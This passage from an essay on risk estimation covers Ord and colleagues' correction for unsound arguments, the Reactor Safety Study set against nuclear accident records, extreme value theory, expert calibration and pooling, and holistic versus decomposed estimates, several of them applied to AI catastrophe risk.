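When a calculation gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, that figure holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for this. If $m$ is the model's figure, $q$ is the chance that the argument behind it is unsound and $r$ is the risk in that case, the corrected probability is

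$$p=(1-q)\,m+q\,r$$

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk in that case is one in a thousand. The probability becomes

$$10^{-6}\times0.99+10^{-3}\times0.01\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

or 11 in a million, 11 times the model's figure. About nine tenths of the risk now comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

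Ord and colleagues also examined a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in which the estimated risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far higher than the estimated risk. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. After the researchers corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was still tiny.

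For most estimates, a mistake in the model could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a million has almost no room below it, so the possibility of a mistake should raise it. The same possibility should lower a probability close to 100 percent, such as a model's estimate that AI is almost certain to bring enormous benefits.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the risk if the model is wrong, and the overall estimate depends heavily on that risk. The model in this table gives a risk of one in a million and has a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

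| Risk if the model is wrong | Corrected probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million | 1,001 times |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticizes writers who similarly assign a modest probability to an implausible claim in arguments about high stakes, without offering much new evidence. The objection applies here too, since anyone can make a reassuring model alarming by choosing a row further down the table.

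A second, independent argument is more useful than a long dispute about that number. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk is one in a thousand when both fail, the corrected probability falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments so that the second and third would still apply if the first failed. AI risk models are seldom this independent because they share assumptions and often experts.

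The correction also matters less for most AI estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If Carlsmith's argument for a 5 percent risk had a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 20 percent, the total would rise only to 6.5 percent. The correction could change Thorstad's estimate of one in five million much more. A 1 percent chance that the six-step product is unsound, with a 1 percent risk in that case, would make the probability about 500 times higher.

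### The Reactor Safety Study and the accident record

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare a detailed risk model with decades of later experience. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way, which implies a range for core melts from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 reactor-years.

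How wrong the estimate looks depends on what counts as an accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) counts one core-damage accident in about 3,840 American reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, adding Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The last column gives the probability of at least that many accidents if the 1975 estimate were right and the accidents were independent.

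| Record | Accidents | Observed rate | Chance under the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| World, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| World, each reactor counted | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The American record alone cannot refute the study, because Siu and colleagues' range for the American rate, about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250, includes the study's estimate of one in 20,000. The world record looks much worse, but the study covered only the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States, and Chernobyl was a very different design. The 0.1 percent figure is also weaker evidence against the study than it appears, because one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. The study's central estimate was probably too low for the reactors of that era, perhaps by a factor of about four, and the upper end of its range seems roughly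 right.

The study team thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Yet Siu and colleagues note that the total included no numerical contribution from earthquakes, fires or floods. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data also made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with a confidence that hid that uncertainty.

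The industry replies that the old record is a poor guide to today's reactors. In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association counts only three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years and says operators have learned from each. Siu and colleagues, who work for the regulator, add that a worldwide count treats very different plants as identical and ignores decades of improvements. Recent models of American plants again give an average of about one in 20,000, but they now include fires, floods and earthquakes.

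Wheatley and colleagues used near misses to test the claim of improvement. If a broken pump and a power cut together had a 1 percent chance of leading to core damage, they count the event as a hundredth of an accident. On this measure, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and now appears to be below one in 10,000. This is good evidence for the industry's reply, but it is not fully independent of the models, because analysts use them to estimate how close each near miss came to an accident. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that the models missed 30 percent of the notable American near misses between 2000 and 2010.

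The reply does not justify the original estimate, because some of the improvements came only after the accident. It also does not justify complete trust in the latest figures. The World Nuclear Association expects some new designs to have a calculated rate of almost one in 10 million. If there is a 1 percent chance that such a calculation is wrong, and the true rate in that case is one in 20,000, the corrected rate is about six times the calculated one.

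The Reactor Safety Study was better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the total risk they posed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying the weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident.

### Exceedance probabilities and extreme value theory

The 1975 study also estimated the probability of accidents of different sizes. For each reactor, it estimated a one in 3 million chance per year of an accident that killed at least ten people soon afterwards, one in 10 million for at least 100, and one in 100 million for at least 1,000. These exceedance probabilities show how quickly the probability fell as the death toll rose, which a median or an expected loss would not show.

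The largest figure for property damage was about $14 billion, or roughly $60 billion in 2015 dollars. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) puts the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion. The two totals may not cover the same costs, but the comparison suggests that the top of the range was too low. The 2015 study estimates a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or between 0.5 and 1.2 percent a year across the world's reactors.

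The same format would also work for benefits. For example, LEAP could ask its experts for the chances that American life expectancy in 2100 exceeds 100, 120 and 150 years.

Extreme value theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating such probabilities beyond the worst case on record. In the usual method, called peaks over threshold, an analyst picks a high threshold $u$, keeps only the losses above it and studies how far they exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, those excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once the threshold is high enough. The chance that a loss $Y$ exceeds the threshold by more than $z$, given that it exceeds it at all, is

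$$P(Y>u+z\mid Y>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. As *Beyond the Norm* (2025) explains, a positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail and a negative one means that losses have an upper limit. When $\xi$ is zero the formula becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$, and very large losses become extremely rare. The average excess is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$, but only if $\xi$ is below 1. At 1 or above it is infinite.

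Small differences in $\xi$ greatly change estimates far beyond the observed data. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a loss above $1 billion, and $\sigma$ is also $1 billion.

| Shape $\xi$ | Average excess over $1 billion | Yearly chance of losing more than $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.25 billion | 1 in 78 million |
| 0.5 | $2 billion | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.8 | $5 billion | 1 in 4,800 |
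| 1.0 | Infinite | 1 in 2,000 |

The usual standard error for $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of losses above the threshold. With 20 such losses and an estimate of 0.5, the 95 percent range is roughly −0.2 to 1.2, so the data fit every row of the table. Lowering the threshold adds more losses, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the formula may then describe the tail poorly.

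Climate researchers have enough records to use this method. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies it to European losses and deaths, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) fits the curve to the most extreme tenth of its simulated data. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, report very little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. The simplest form of the method also assumes that past and future losses come from the same distribution, but AI systems and how people use them change quickly.

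Theory alone cannot establish how likely or how large extreme outcomes would be. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) shows mathematically how a heavy-tailed loss could arise when some quantity, such as the resources behind an AI system, passes a critical point. The result depends on how that quantity is distributed, which nobody has measured.

The method is more promising for the behaviour of AI models, because developers can generate as many test cases as their budget allows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses it to predict how the risk of an undesired answer grows as a model handles more queries. The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble later ones, and the researchers say they could still add uncertainty estimates and check how well the curve fits the data. Even a perfect forecast of dangerous answers would not predict how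 many people would act on them or how much damage those people would do.

Until better data exist, the formula is most useful as a stress test. SaferAI, which recommends modelling fat tails separately, could publish the chance of a $100 billion loss under several values of $\xi$. If a decision looks safe at $\xi = 0.2$ but reckless at $\xi = 0.8$, whether it is safe depends on a value that nobody yet knows.

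### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

If data are scarce, most of the numbers have to come from experts, whose ranges tend to be too narrow. Touzet and colleagues call for calibrated elicitation, which means checking how well experts' stated confidence matches their accuracy. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Before experts estimate the unknown quantity, they answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

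A well-calibrated expert should miss about two of 20 questions. Someone who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 2,400 attempts. Cooke's method scores experts on both their calibration and how informative their ranges are, because anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. Experts with better scores get more weight in the combined answer, and those with very poor calibration may get none.

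The evidence is mixed on whether weighting by score makes ranges wide enough. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method. They repeatedly set the weights with some of the known-answer questions and tested the result on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, weighting by score beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The score-weighted answers did better because they were much more informative, although they were less well calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones. Scoring can therefore improve an estimate overall while narrowing its range, which is a drawback for anyone worried about the tails.

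Analysts can use the scores to widen ranges. Suppose an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the ranges should be almost twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. A range of $1 million to $100 million would become about $110,000 to $900 million.

This repair works only for outcomes common enough for the questions to test. Suppose that for each of 20 questions, experts also name a loss that they think has a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, but the real chance is one in 100. There would still be an 82 percent chance that none of the actual losses exceeded the ones they named. The questions must also be about past events, so a good score on ordinary cyberattacks is weak evidence of skill at judging an attack that only AI makes possible.

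### Pooling experts who disagree

Even well-calibrated experts will disagree about AI, and the rule for combining their answers can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 30 percent. The mean is 10.4 percent and the median is 1 percent. A third rule converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, and takes their geometric mean:

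$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\right)^{1/3}\approx0.0163$$

Converting back gives 1.6 percent. Changing one expert's answer shows how differently the rules behave.

| Three experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |

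The mean of the experts' estimates is the right one to use if exactly one expert has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also keeps the probabilities of separate outcomes adding up to 100 percent. But the most worried expert's estimate accounts for nearly all of the total, whether or not that expert has a good argument.

The median protects against one careless or dishonest answer, but it would stay at 1 percent even if the highest estimate were 99 percent. It therefore discards the warning that a decision-maker might most want to hear.

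The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1 to 1 percent as about as large as a move from 1 to 9 percent, because both multiply the odds by roughly ten. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, it gives 3.2 percent either way, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 18.8 percent if the analyst pools first and 16.1 percent if the experts update first. But a single estimate of zero makes the pooled result zero, and a very low estimate may reflect an expert's preference for small numbers more than any evidence.

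The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean should depend on why the experts disagree. When they hold rival theories, such as whether advanced AI is easy or hard to control, the arithmetic mean is best because it preserves the chance that the theory implying more danger is right. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when experts share a theory but their rough estimates have errors on a logarithmic scale. Few surveys collect enough information about experts' reasons to tell these situations apart, so organisers should publish the individual answers.

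Pooling can also narrow estimates of size. Suppose one expert is sure an attack would cost $1 billion and another is sure it would cost $100 billion. Averaging their figures gives $50.5 billion, which neither expects, with no range around it. Averaging their distributions gives an even chance of $1 billion or $100 billion, which has the same mean but keeps both extremes.

### Comparing holistic and decomposed estimates

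Another way to check an estimate is to make it twice, once as a whole and once from its parts. The most relevant evidence on which method is more accurate comes from experiments that Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of quantities with known answers. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates worse for other problems.

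Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose people's estimates of each of four factors are typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the product is

$$2^{\sqrt4}=4$$

Breaking an estimate into four factors is an improvement if direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but makes the estimate worse if they are typically wrong by a factor of three. If each factor is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the combined error can reach $2^4=16$. Decomposition therefore helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. This may be true for the cost of a familiar cyberattack, where there are records for some factors. It is less clear for the chance of losing control of AI, where experts are unsure about every step.

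The two estimates are most informative when different people make them. Suppose a panel is randomly split in two, and one half gives a median holistic estimate of 5 percent while the other half's step probabilities multiply to 1 percent. When the organiser asks, the holistic group attributes two percentage points of its figure to routes outside the model. The other group re-estimates its later steps, this time taking care to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and its product rises to 1.8 percent.

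Adding the outside routes brings the decomposed figure to 3.8 percent. Omitted routes and neglected dependence between the steps therefore account for most of the gap between the decomposed and holistic estimates. The remaining 1.2 points could come from different definitions of catastrophe, or from a vivid story influencing the holistic group. If a long list of separate risks gives a higher total than the holistic estimate, the organiser should check for double counting and the unpacking effect.

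The holistic estimate can also supply the number that Ord and colleagues found so hard to choose. If there is a 20 percent chance that the decomposed model is unsound, and the holistic figure stands in for the risk in that case, the combined estimate is

$$0.8\times3.8+0.2\times5\approx4.0$$

or 4 percent. This works only if the holistic group gives its figure before seeing the model. People who have already read a detailed account of one route to catastrophe may simply repeat its errors.
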